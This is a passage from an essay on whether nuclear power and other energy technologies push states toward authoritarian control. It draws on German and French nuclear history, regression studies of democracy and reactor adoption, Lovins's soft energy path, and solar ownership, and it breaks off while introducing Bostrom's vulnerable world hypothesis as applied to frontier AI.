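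In *Atomare Demokratie. Eine Geschichte der Kernenergie in Deutschland* (2022), the historian Frank Uekötter argues that a robust democratic culture led West Germany to abandon a technology with serious economic and technical defects. According to Augustine's review of the book, a flood of publications, parliamentary hearings and lawsuits between 1977 and 1979 forced activists to learn the subject and find arguments that would stand up in court. Most protesters respected the law, and in Uekötter's view the police generally used force judiciously. However, he thinks the bitterness of the 1980s battle over a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria was bad for democracy.

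Uekötter's account of police restraint is hard to reconcile with the Robert Jungk Bibliothek's description of the 1977 Brokdorf protest, which says police used brutal force to discourage others. He may be right about the decades as a whole but wrong about particular days. Augustine also thinks he gives the movement too little credit. She argues that its lawsuits delayed projects, its pressure for better safety raised costs, and its arguments helped the Green Party to rise. If she is right, the protesters were responsible for much of what Uekötter attributes to democratic culture.

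Jungk and Uekötter disagree less than their titles suggest. Jungk wrote about a country that passed "a certain stage" in building nuclear installations, and West Germany stopped short of it. In 1989 the electricity companies behind the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant dropped it in favour of reprocessing in France, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. Jungk put his hope in citizens' movements. If his warning helped to stop the plutonium industry, it also removed the evidence that could have shown whether he was right. But West Germany relied on plants abroad. Windscale was already reprocessing German fuel in the 1970s, so some of the guarding and risk that Jungk described fell on people in Cumbria.

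For comparison, Uekötter's chapter on East Germany argues that the political system affected how the country ran its nuclear industry. Without markets or democracy to correct mistakes, he argues, the nuclear programme kept running even when it conflicted with scientific facts. East Germany was a dictatorship before it had reactors, so reactors did not make it one.

### France has the nearest thing to a plutonium economy

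France comes closest to the country that Hayes and Ayres described. It gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, reprocesses the used fuel at La Hague in Normandy, and sends the plutonium across the country to a fuel plant in the south. Some of its ordinary reactors then burn the fuel. La Hague handles about 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which roughly 1 percent is plutonium:

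1,000 tonnes × 0.01 = 10 tonnes of plutonium a year

The American forecasts had assumed that companies might ship more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium a year by 2000, a hundred times as much.

Many of the decisions behind France's nuclear system were not very democratic. In 1974 the government launched its big expansion of nuclear power without a vote in parliament, and it has kept details of plutonium shipments secret. But the country had a strong central state, with engineers in powerful positions, long before it had reactors, as the history of its railways shows.

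On 31 July 1977 a French police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young physics teacher, at a demonstration against the Superphénix breeder reactor at Creys-Malville, which the government gave up twenty years later. In 2014 another police grenade killed a young man, Rémi Fraisse, at a protest against a dam. The common factor is the way French police handle demonstrations, including the weapons they carry. The Creys-Malville protest was about nuclear power, but the dam case suggests that the danger to protesters did not depend on that.

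The workers at La Hague are a better test of Jungk's claim that the industry silences its own people. Some contract workers avoided the required radiation samples because their own employers ran the health checks. Yet the workers went on strike from September to December 1976, and their unionists spoke openly to a foreign journalist. Bernard Laponche, who worked for the French nuclear authority and was a leading member of the same union federation, publicly criticised the plants' safety. The Robert Jungk Bibliothek credits the workers' protests with stricter safety measures. It also notes that conditions in the plants no longer get public attention, so it is hard to know whether later workers could speak as freely.

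The most important recent restriction is a 2015 law that made unauthorised entry to nuclear sites a specific offence, punishable by prison. The French parliament passed it after Greenpeace activists had repeatedly broken into sites to show that their security was poor. The law covers only entry to these sites, and people had no general right to trespass before it. But it also punishes peaceful protesters who want to expose weak security, and if it deters them, the public may hear less about the problem.

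### How the predictions turned out

The table compares the critics' predictions with what happened in these four countries. Several came true in one country but failed or were never tested in another.

| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employers or the state investigate workers' politics and private lives | American reactor owners check backgrounds and mental stability, but not beliefs; the West German secret service bugged Traube | Substitute found in the United States; came true in Traube's case, illegally |
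| Police and companies watch peaceful opponents | American police and companies kept files; detectives collected names and political leanings at Sizewell | Came true, but without a plutonium economy to explain it |
| A special armed police protects nuclear power | Britain armed a force in 1976, which now also guards other energy sites | Came true, and did not stay confined to the plants |
| Secrecy spreads from weapons to civil power | Britain extended D-notices to civil nuclear matters; France keeps plutonium shipments secret | Came true in part |
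| Police search whole districts, and the government may detain people or impose martial law | None of the four countries has faced a known theft of enough plutonium for a bomb | The condition never arose |
| Courts and legislatures loosen control as stocks grow | Britain widened police powers, then narrowed searches; German judges strengthened the right to protest | Mixed in Britain; premise dropped in West Germany |
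| Only a totalitarian state may be able to run reactors safely as the main energy source | France still holds competitive elections | Wrong so far; armed guards and escorts were enough |

France's record is the strongest evidence against Hayes. His defenders could say that France does not quite meet his condition, because reactors supply most of its electricity but not most of its energy, since cars and many homes burn oil and gas. They could also say that the disaster is still to come, but that reply is getting weaker after more than forty years of heavy reliance on reactors.

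The weaker thesis, that plutonium puts steady pressure on liberty, is harder to judge because neither Britain nor France handled plutonium on the scale forecast for America. In the invented shipment example, cutting shipments a hundredfold met the safety target without any surveillance, and France moves about a hundredth of the plutonium that forecasters expected America to move. The pressure did not appear at ten tonnes a year, but it might still appear at a thousand.

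If Britain and France have each gone fifty years without losing enough plutonium for a bomb, those hundred years would justify 95 percent confidence only that such thefts happen less than about once every 33 years in each country. Ayres could accept that record and still expect a theft, followed by the searches and detentions he described.

Britain and France show that a free country can separate plutonium for decades at a modest scale. But security measures don't always shrink when the original reason for them fades. British nuclear police took on more work while the country was giving up on plutonium fuel.

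The United States may now supply some of the missing evidence. In May 2026 the Energy Department chose Oklo and four other companies to negotiate for plutonium from old warheads, which they would use as reactor fuel. Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, reports that private companies would have access to weapons-grade plutonium for the first time. The Biden administration had planned to dilute and bury it. The Department of Energy (2026) hopes to turn a "government waste liability" into "a national energy asset". Three Democratic members of Congress had already warned that such transfers would raise the risk of weapons reaching terrorists. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, notes that the country has no mixed oxide reactors, so the companies also have to build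 reactors that can burn the fuel.

The plan involves 19.7 tonnes of plutonium, according to a statement by campaign groups in *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (nuclear-news, 2026). That is nearly 5,000 times Hayes's figure for a critical mass, but only about a fiftieth of what the 1970s forecasters expected the industry to ship each year. In September 2026 the groups demanded a public review under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Ayres had relied on the same law to argue that officials must study the effects on civil liberties before any company received plutonium.

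## Does nuclear power go with authoritarian government?

France, Britain, West Germany and the United States all had elected governments before they built reactors, and still had them afterwards. Many other countries were dictatorships when they built theirs, and China, which is building more reactors than any other country, is a one-party state. Authoritarian governments may be more likely to adopt nuclear power, or nuclear power may make governments more authoritarian. The nuclear-state thesis depends on the second claim. If dictators find reactors easier to build because nobody can sue them or vote them out, countries with reactors could be less free on average even if no reactor had ever reduced anyone's freedom.

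### Are less democratic countries likelier to build reactors?

Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020), in *Democratic quality and nuclear power*, studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2017. They used a multinomial logistic regression to estimate how a country's characteristics change its chances of outcomes such as introducing nuclear power, continuing to use it or doing without it. Less democratic countries were more likely to introduce it, and countries with at least one nuclear warhead were more likely to keep using it. According to Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, the warhead effect was almost fourfold, while democracy made a difference only to a country's first plants.

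A related model by an overlapping team shows how researchers measure democracy and how large its effect might be. Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Power Worldwide*, compared 177 countries in 2017 using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation. It rates each country from 1 (most free) to 7 on political rights, such as fair elections and an effective opposition, and again on civil liberties, such as free speech and independent courts. The team combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 1:

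(14 − political rights − civil liberties) / 12

A country rated 4 on both scales scores (14 − 4 − 4) / 12, or 0.5.

The team then sorted the countries into 31 with a working reactor, 37 "potential newcomers" that had signed at least one nuclear cooperation agreement, and 109 others. The estimated coefficient of freedom for the newcomers was −2.512. In this kind of model, raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives the change in the odds:

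e^(−2.512) ≈ 0.08

A one-point improvement on either Freedom House scale cut a country's odds of being a potential newcomer by about a fifth. So a country with the highest freedom score had about a twelfth of the odds of an otherwise similar country with the lowest.

This is a large effect, but signing an agreement is much easier than building a reactor. Only four of the 37 potential newcomers were building one. The classification relied on information from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body that had listed Syria and Rwanda both as considering nuclear power and as countries where it was not a policy option.

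For countries that already had working reactors, the coefficient was +2.671, which would make them freer than similar countries without reactors. But the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.8 and +6.1, so the model doesn't show whether these countries are more or less free than the others.

### Suppliers, demand and timing

Brutschin and colleagues disputed the finding about democracy. They studied 79 countries between 1950 and 2018, all of which had at some point expressed interest in nuclear power and had an electricity grid big enough for a reactor. They looked for the year each country's first sizable commercial reactor joined the grid.

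Fast-growing demand for electricity had the largest effect. A country whose consumption had been growing by more than 2 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of one large reactor's annual output, had more than ten times the odds of introducing nuclear power. Dependence on imported fuel tripled the odds, and a larger economy roughly doubled them. Foreign policy close to that of the United States, a major supplier, may have raised the odds by half. The type of government had no statistically significant effect.

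They offered two explanations for why Neumann and colleagues had reached a different result. The first is COMECON, the Soviet-led economic bloc. Hungary and Bulgaria got reactors from the Soviet Union because they were its allies, and they were one-party states for the same reason. This is the third-factor problem that Elster raised.

The second explanation is timing. Suppose the world has 60 dictatorships and 40 democracies before 1990, and one in five of each group introduces nuclear power. After 1990 there are 40 dictatorships and 60 democracies, and only one in twenty of each group does so.

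| Period | Dictatorships that adopt | Democracies that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| After 1990 | 2 of 40 | 3 of 60 |
| Both periods together | 14 of 100 | 11 of 100 |

If countries adopt nuclear power less often as democracy spreads, dictatorships can look more likely to adopt it over the whole period, even if dictatorships and democracies adopted it at the same rate in each half. Something like this did happen, because by the early 1990s, just as democracy was spreading, almost every country that wanted reactors and could build them already had them.

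Brutschin and colleagues did not rule out an effect of democracy, and their method could hide one. Their sample included only countries that had expressed interest in nuclear power, so if dictators are quicker to express interest, it leaves out part of the difference between dictatorships and democracies. They also found that opening electricity to market competition halved the odds of introducing nuclear power. Rich democracies often opened their electricity markets, so they may have attributed some of the effect of democracy to competition.

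Kim and Yim (2023) note that other studies also disagree. One found that democracy speeds up reactor construction, another that autocracy does, and a third that democracy made no difference to whether a country started building.

Nuclear weapons could link reactors to secretive government if countries built reactors to help them make bombs. But Fuhrmann (2012) examined 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 in *Splitting Atoms* and concluded that they built reactors mostly to meet growing energy needs and make their supply more secure. Brutschin and colleagues at first found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were five times as likely to introduce nuclear power. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they took account of the economy and foreign policy, perhaps because large economies tend to want both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Italy, Germany, Japan and Canada all built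 reactors without building bombs.

Democracy does seem to affect what happens after an accident. Fuhrmann found that major accidents made countries much less likely to build reactors, especially if they were democracies or had no reactors yet. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, that public fear was not the only reason. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and these donations were associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. If elections give both frightened voters and rival industries a way to stop reactors, dictatorships will end up building a larger share of them, even if plutonium itself does not require authoritarian government.

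### Countries that became democracies with reactors running

To test whether reactors make a state more authoritarian, researchers need to follow countries after they adopt nuclear power. Several countries that ran reactors under authoritarian rule later became democracies.

| Country | First reactor on the grid | Government at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1968 | Franco's dictatorship | Free elections in 1977 |
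| Argentina | 1974 | Elected | Military coup in 1976, free elections in 1983 |
| South Korea | 1977 | Authoritarian president | Direct presidential election in 1987 |
| Taiwan | 1977 | One-party rule under martial law | Martial law ended in 1987, direct presidential election in 1996 |
| Ukraine | 1977 | Soviet one-party rule | Independence and a contested presidential election in 1991 |
| Brazil | 1982 | Military | Civilian president in 1985, direct presidential election in 1989 |

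These cases show that a state with reactors can become a democracy. They are weaker evidence against the claim that reactors make this harder, because they include only countries that became democracies. China and Iran have reactors and are still authoritarian, but so are many countries without reactors. A fair test would compare how often dictatorships with and without reactors became democracies, adjusting for wealth because richer countries are more likely to have reactors.

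Most of these countries have also used uranium fuel without recycling its plutonium on a commercial scale, so their experience counts against Hayes more than against Ayres, whose argument was about commercial plutonium.

Elected governments could also give up nuclear plants their countries had already paid for. Spain's government halted several half-built plants in 1984. Ferdinand Marcos had a reactor built in the Philippines, but the government that replaced him in 1986 never started it. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished plant, and Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Taiwan shut its last reactor in 2025. In these countries the people Winner expected to look like dreamers won, though the countries had invested fairly little compared with France.

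A few countries lost democracy after their first reactor started, but none of these takeovers depended on a need to protect nuclear material. Argentina's coup came in 1976, only two years after its first reactor started. But the army had overthrown several governments before the country had any reactors, and the officers justified the 1976 coup by pointing to guerrilla violence and economic chaos. Pakistan's first small reactor began operating in 1972, and the army seized power in 1977 after a disputed election. The army had also seized power in 1958. In India, which had run reactors since 1969, Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975 after a court ruled against her own election. She was voted out in 1977.

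Ukraine has faced a harder test, because it gets about half its electricity from reactors. It imposed martial law in 2022 and postponed elections because Russia had invaded. These measures resemble the emergency Ayres feared, but the reactors did not cause them. Russian troops also seized the country's largest nuclear plant during the invasion.

### The same reactors under different governments

Researchers can compare reactors across political systems, as they did factories. Finland's first reactor came from the Soviet Union, with safety and control equipment from the German company Siemens and the American company Westinghouse. A reactor from Sweden joined the Finnish grid a year later. Finland, a democracy, was running both Soviet and Western reactors while Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both one-party states, ran Soviet ones. After 1989 those two countries held free elections and kept running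 their reactors.

France adapted an American design for most of its plants but organised the industry differently. One state-owned company runs all the French power reactors, while dozens of companies, many of them private, have run the American ones under a federal regulator. In the Soviet Union, central ministries that answered to the party leadership ran the reactors, as they ran most of industry. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the Chernobyl explosion. That secrecy fits Jungk's fears, but the Soviet government had kept disasters secret long before it had nuclear power.

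Some researchers think that centralised governments, such as France's, can build reactors more easily, even against their citizens' wishes. Sorge and colleagues, who cite Winner's essay, say that centralist policy with very limited public participation always drives the decision to introduce nuclear power. Even if that is how governments made the decision, it doesn't follow that the industry can grow only under central control. In 1986 the United States had more nuclear plants than any other country, and they had many separate owners.

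Nuclear power seems to need a government that will share the financial risk. A reactor costs billions before it earns anything, and the owner waits decades to recover the money. In a competitive market, few companies will accept that without help. Brutschin and colleagues concluded that countries with such markets should support investors if they want reactors. Both democracies and dictatorships can do this. In South Korea, a democracy, the government controls the electricity company that built the first reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

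### Who is building reactors now

In July 2019, according to Sorge and colleagues, 46 reactors were under construction, including ten in China, seven in India and five in Russia. Makarin and colleagues cite a count of 51, with only three in western and central Europe and two in the United States. The two American reactors, the four in the United Arab Emirates and the two in Belarus have all since started up, and China's lead has grown. Most reactors are now being built in Asia and in countries that buy them from Russia, and many of these countries have authoritarian governments. But India, which had the second-largest programme in the 2019 count, holds competitive elections.

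The same factors that confuse the historical comparison also confuse this one. China's demand for electricity has grown enormously, while demand has grown slowly in Europe and North America, which already had many reactors. Construction costs also differ. The two reactors built in the American state of Georgia were supposed to cost $14 billion, but by 2019 the estimate had reached $23 billion. Makarin and colleagues estimate that recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each and took four to six years to build. They blame much of the Western cost on regulators who add new requirements during construction, often because citizens and interest groups can still object. If so, democracy makes reactors more expensive, and perhaps safer, but that is not evidence either way about whether reactors threaten democracy.

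Russian loans explain many of the other projects. Russia agreed to finance 90 percent of the cost of the plants in Belarus and Bangladesh. Egypt had talked about nuclear power since the 1990s, but began serious negotiations only when Russia offered to pay for nearly everything. Jordan ended its agreement after Russia offered no substantial money. Russia's interest in influence abroad may have done more than the countries' own forms of government to decide which of them got reactors.

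These loans could still affect a country's politics. Bangladesh's plant cost $12.65 billion, almost half as much as the country's total foreign debt at the time. The buyer of a Russian reactor may also depend on Russia for fuel and maintenance for decades. But dependence on a foreign state is different from the domestic police power that Jungk predicted.

In most of the authoritarian countries now building reactors, authoritarian rule came before nuclear power. The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for about forty years before the country's first power reactor joined the grid, and Alexander Lukashenko had been president of Belarus for 19 years when construction began there. Building a reactor has not kept every ruler in power, either. Sheikh Hasina's government ordered Bangladesh's first nuclear plant, but protesters forced her out as prime minister in August 2024, before the plant had produced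 any electricity.

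## Is decentralised energy inherently democratic?

The idea that some tools suit free people is older than solar panels. If plutonium pushes a society towards central authority, another energy source might push it towards freedom. Hayes thought scattered solar equipment would do so, and Winner used solar advocates as his example of the weaker version of the thesis.

### Mumford's two kinds of technology

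The American historian Lewis Mumford argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal power, and in which the craftsman or farmer stays in charge even when he uses machines. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined writing, mathematics and irrigation with forced labour to organise armies of workers into what were effectively machines made of people. These were powerful, but one missing link in the chain of command could stop everything. Mumford thought automation had removed this weakness by replacing workers who might disobey.

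He also argued that people in democracies accept such a system because it offers them a "magnificent bribe". Everybody may have food, transport, medical care and entertainment, as long as they want only what the system supplies.

Mumford defined democracy as giving final authority to the whole community over any part of it, and thought it most visible in small groups whose members meet face to face. This definition counts against large systems before anyone looks at how voters control them. Mumford also wrote that craftsmen kept some freedom in their workshops even while they paid tribute to the most oppressive regimes. By his account, democratic technics coexisted with despotism for thousands of years, so it can't be enough to produce a free government. He presented his essay as a warning but denied that the danger came from any specific invention.

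### Lovins's soft path

Amory Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, applied a similar division to energy policy. Lovins was an American physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain. He described a "hard path", on which the United States would rapidly build large, centralised plants, mostly to make electricity. On the "soft path", Americans would use energy more efficiently, move to small renewable sources, and burn fossil fuels sparingly in the meantime. He gave soft technologies five characteristics:

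- They use renewable flows of energy, such as sun, wind and plant growth.
- They are diverse, so the total supply comes from many modest contributions.
- They are flexible, and people can understand and use them without rare skills.
- Their size and location match the need.
- The quality of their energy matches the task.

About 58 percent of the energy Americans used went to heat, and only 8 percent to jobs that required electricity. A power station wastes about two-thirds of its fuel, so Lovins compared using electricity to warm a room to "cutting butter with a chainsaw". He preferred to warm the room directly with sunlight. He rejected huge solar collectors in the desert for the same reasons, writing that "not all solar technologies are soft".

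This makes part of his political claim true by definition. A solar plant that is large, remote and hard to understand isn't soft, so it can't be a counter-example. Researchers can still test whether solar and wind power stay soft once people build them in quantity.

Lovins thought the hard path would damage democracy even without plutonium. Big plants need more money, skilled labour and special sites than markets would give them, so governments would have to take these from weaker groups. Suburbs would get the power while rural people lived beside the plants. Users would depend on a distant technical elite. A single rifleman could probably black out a city, which might tempt governments to put the grid under military-style guard. He therefore concluded that nuclear power would be unattractive even if it were clean, safe and cheap.

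Others had argued that a soft path would itself be repressive, because governments would have to force people to save energy. Lovins admitted that such a policy was imaginable, but he saw no reason to punish people for failing to insulate their roofs when tax incentives and education would work.

### The critics' replies

The government's nuclear energy officials wanted help judging Lovins's plan, and Oak Ridge, Weinberg's old laboratory, hired three groups of consultants to review it. *A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Paths* (Simard, 1978) summarises their reports. The sponsor had an interest in the outcome, but several of the political objections are good.

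The Energy Research Group argued that a society needs some central authority to achieve equity and justice. If sunny suburbs supply themselves while tenants in shaded flats can't, local control leaves the tenants with the higher bill, but a national authority can make the suburbs share the cost. The group added that small local bodies are as likely as multinational companies to become impersonal and bureaucratic, and that mass-producing soft devices would take a considerable manufacturing and distribution network. Lovins had counted on mass production to make small devices cheap, using the car industry as his example.

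A second firm, Donovan, Hamester and Rattien, thought that soft technologies would restrict where people could live. District heating works best where houses are close together. Neighbours who share a heat store also have to make decisions about it together, which Mumford might have welcomed but many people would rather pay a utility to do for them.

The Energy Research Group also disputed the cost of the soft path. According to Simard, the group estimated that following it to 2000 would cost between $2.1 trillion and $4.1 trillion, while Lovins had put President Ford's ten-year energy programme at over $1 trillion. If the group was right, Lovins's argument that large capital needs lead to government direction would also apply to his own plan.

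Bradley (2011), in *Remembering the Birth of Conservationism*, makes this objection from a free-market position. He says the bailouts and subsidies that Lovins blamed on the hard path come from political favours, which large plants don't require, and that the soft path needed government mandates too. Forty years on, in Trellis' *A trip down the soft energy path*, Lovins blamed the slow growth of renewables on federal policies that were largely hostile for 32 of those years. He had sketched a future in which soft technologies met virtually all American energy needs by 2025, but in 2015 renewables of every size supplied 10 percent. Both men describe an energy market that governments shaped heavily, so neither can show what people would have chosen in a free one.

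The University of California reviewers accepted that Lovins might be right about large plants, but said his arguments justified only exploring other paths, not choosing a particular one. In *The Soft Energy Controversy*, Ghosn credits Lovins with showing that energy choices are political, but questions whether choosing between hard and soft energy can produce a different society.

### Mitchell on coal and oil

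The historian Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal gave workers power because it was concentrated, which is a reason to doubt that dispersed energy is more democratic. Most of a country's energy came out of a few coalfields and travelled along a few railway lines to a few ports, so a strike at any of these points could stop it. Miners also worked underground, out of their managers' sight. Seow's study of Fushun qualified Mitchell's account of coal and mass democracy.

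Oil took much of this power away. It needs fewer workers, who stay on the surface under supervision, and pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did. If a strike closes one port, the owner can send the tanker to another. Oil's share of the world's energy rose from about 1.5 percent in 1900 to 42 percent in 1974, according to 4TU.Ethics. Mitchell argued that American planners encouraged Europe's switch to oil after the war partly to weaken the unions, and that Marshall Plan money paid for refineries, oil-fired boilers and roads. British miners could still bring the country to a halt in 1972 and 1974, and they helped bring down Edward Heath's government, but lost to Margaret Thatcher's a decade later.

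Lovins warned that with a centralised grid "a few discontented people become able to turn off a country". He meant saboteurs, and feared how the state would respond. The miners Mitchell describes could also turn off a country, and they won the vote and the eight-hour day. A concentrated energy supply can therefore give governments a reason to police people and give those people a way to make demands. A village that runs on its own solar panels is hard to coerce, but its people can't win concessions from a government by switching off their panels.

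### Who owns the turbines and panels

Lovins's claim is easier to test against what people have built if we consider separately how big the device is, who owns it, who makes it and who controls the grid it feeds. Denmark and Germany are the best-known examples of citizen ownership.

Danish wind power grew largely through local cooperatives. Around 2001, roughly 100,000 Danish families owned shares in turbines. A cooperative with thousands of members owned half of the Middelgrunden wind farm off Copenhagen, which opened in 2000, and the city's electricity company owned the other half. Later, Denmark held tenders for much larger offshore farms, which only big companies could afford to build. From 2009, developers had to offer local residents at least a fifth of the shares in new wind farms, but parliament replaced this rule in 2020 with other kinds of compensation.

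Germany guaranteed small producers a fixed price for twenty years, so a farmer with a few panels could get a bank loan. By 2010 private individuals and farmers owned about half of the country's renewable capacity. By 2019 their share had fallen to about 40 percent, and auctions had replaced fixed prices for larger projects. Bidders have to pay for planning before they know whether they have won. A large firm can spread that risk over many bids, but a village usually has only one project.

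The government tried to protect citizens in the 2017 wind auctions by giving easier terms to companies with at least ten local members. These companies won more than 90% of the capacity. But commercial developers had organised many of them to get the easier terms, and few of the projects went ahead on time. The government withdrew the main privileges the next year.

In both countries ownership became more concentrated as the rules and the size of projects changed, although the wind and sunlight were the same. Bigger turbines did play a part, because a modern offshore turbine costs far more than a cooperative of neighbours can raise. Solar panels put less pressure on small owners, since a panel on a balcony works much like one in a desert. By mid-2025 Germans had registered more than a million plug-in systems, which tenants can hang from a balcony. At the legal limit of 800 watts each, a million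 of them come to:

1,000,000 × 800 watts = 0.8 gigawatts

Germany had over 100 gigawatts of solar capacity by then, so those million systems made up less than one percent of it. Citizens can therefore make up the great majority of owners but hold only a small share of the capacity.

### Roofs, deserts and Pakistan

RMI, the institute that Lovins founded, published *The Road Not Yet Taken* in 2026 for the essay's fiftieth anniversary. *The Road Not Yet Taken* reports that the cost of solar panels has fallen 99.9 percent since 1976. Cheap panels suit households, but also the desert plants that Lovins rejected. In recent years roughly three-fifths of the world's new solar capacity has gone into large plants, and most of the rest onto the roofs of homes and businesses.

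People may not own the solar panels on their own roofs. In 2021 the Chinese government chose 676 counties for a rooftop solar programme, and in many of them a single company, often state-owned, got the work. Families commonly rent their roofs to the company, which sells the electricity. By mid-2025 China had more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar capacity, far more than any other country, and it remained a one-party state. This is strong evidence that solar energy doesn't require democracy, though its advocates didn't claim that it did, and some evidence against the weaker claim that the two go together.

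Pakistan is closer to what Lovins hoped for. Electricity prices rose steeply after the government cut subsidies to meet the terms of its international loans. Families, farmers and factory owners then chose to buy Chinese solar panels, without a national plan calling for it. The country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, more than a third of the capacity of all the power stations on its grid. Ember, an energy research group, estimated that solar supplied about a quarter of Pakistan's electricity in the first four months of 2025, more than any other source.

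But when people who can afford panels buy less from the grid, more of its fixed costs fall on everyone else. Pakistan's government had promised to pay many power stations whether or not anyone used their electricity. Suppose 100 customers share a fixed cost of 100,000 rupees, or 1,000 each. If the 20 richest stop buying, the other 80 must pay 1,250 each, which gives more of them a reason to leave. In March 2025 ministers backed a plan to cut the price that new solar owners would get for their surplus power from 27 rupees a unit to 10. The Energy Research Group had this kind of problem in mind when it warned in the 1970s that equity needs a central authority.

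Solar panels in Pakistan gave their owners some independence from a failing electricity system, but no more control over the state. In November 2025, while panel imports were booming, a constitutional amendment put all three armed services under the army chief. So far there is no sign that the panels have affected politics, though a year or two is too short to judge any slow effect.

### Factories and switches

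A household that owns its solar panels still depends on whoever made them. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of panel manufacture. Its share was even higher for wafers, the thin slices of silicon used in solar cells.

In 2021 researchers at Sheffield Hallam University estimated that about 45 percent of the world's solar-grade polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels, came from Xinjiang in western China. They found that manufacturers there took part in state labour transfer programmes for Uyghurs and other minorities, or bought from suppliers that did. They relied mostly on company and government documents, because independent investigators can't work freely in Xinjiang. China says the programmes are voluntary, but workers can hardly refuse a state placement when refusal may lead to detention.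 Since June 2022 American law has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise.

Purifying silicon takes a lot of heat and electricity, and large plants do it more cheaply than small ones. The technology therefore favours big factories, but Chinese industrial policy and cheap coal power better explain why so many are in China. Sujatha Raman, whom 4TU.Ethics cites, argued in 2013 that the supply of materials for renewable energy was coming to resemble the fossil fuel business.

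Depending on other countries for solar panels is still different from depending on them for fuel. War with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and caused shortages of oil and gas within weeks. If China stopped exporting panels, countries would struggle to build new solar plants, but the existing ones would keep working for decades.

The inverter is a more immediate weakness. It turns a panel's direct current into the alternating current that homes use, and many inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can update them. In November 2024 a commercial dispute involving the Chinese manufacturer Deye left some American owners with inverters that didn't work. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The report didn't show that anyone had used them for sabotage. Lithuania had already passed a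 law to block Chinese companies from remotely controlling its larger solar, wind and battery sites.

The danger depends on how many inverters one company can reach. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. If a typical home system produces 5 kilowatts at noon, switching off 600,000 of them would use up the whole reserve:

600,000 × 5 kilowatts = 3 gigawatts

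Lovins thought that many small energy sources would be harder to disrupt than a few big ones. He was right about an attacker with a rifle, but when thousands of rooftop solar systems share a remote control system, they can be disrupted together, like a single power station.

Governments may also want to be able to switch off rooftop solar panels. Supply on a shared grid has to match demand at every moment, and too much solar power at noon can be as dangerous as too little. Since September 2020, South Australia, a state in a democracy, has required new rooftop systems to let an authorised company disconnect them when the grid operator orders it. Owners who install batteries and leave the grid escape this control, but they lose the backup the grid provides.

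| Part of the system | What the technology fixes | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the device | Panels work at almost any size; the cheapest wind turbines are large | Whether to build on roofs or in deserts |
| Ownership | Very little, though a household can afford a panel and could never buy a reactor | Fixed prices or auctions, cooperatives or companies, who can borrow |
| Supply chain | Cheap polysilicon favours large factories | Where the factories are and how their owners treat workers |
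| Grid control | Someone, or some automatic rule, must balance a shared grid | Who holds the switch, and which court or parliament limits its use |

Solar power has one clear political advantage over a plutonium economy. A thief can't destroy a city with a stolen solar panel, so no government needs to investigate the owner's friends or opinions to keep the public safe. Ayres's argument for surveillance therefore doesn't apply, whether the panel belongs to a family, a cooperative or the Chinese state.

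## Is frontier AI a technology that requires central control?

Ayres's case for surveillance doesn't cover solar power, but some writers think it will cover frontier AI, because a capable enough model could help a few people make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Others make a separate prediction, that governments will take control of AI whether or not safety requires it.

### Bostrom's black ball

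In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) made the most general argument that a technology could require extensive policing. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

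Bostrom illustrated this with an alternative history in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, also found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would have the same idea, and confiscation would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Governments would fall back on paid informers, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring, which Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario. He attributes it to luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

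Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every attack, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. A few people would also destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is:

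8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 people

If 8,000 people could each destroy a city, police who stopped 99 percent of them would still lose 80 cities. Policing would have to be almost perfect, and Bostrom described what that might involve. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 percent of its economic output.

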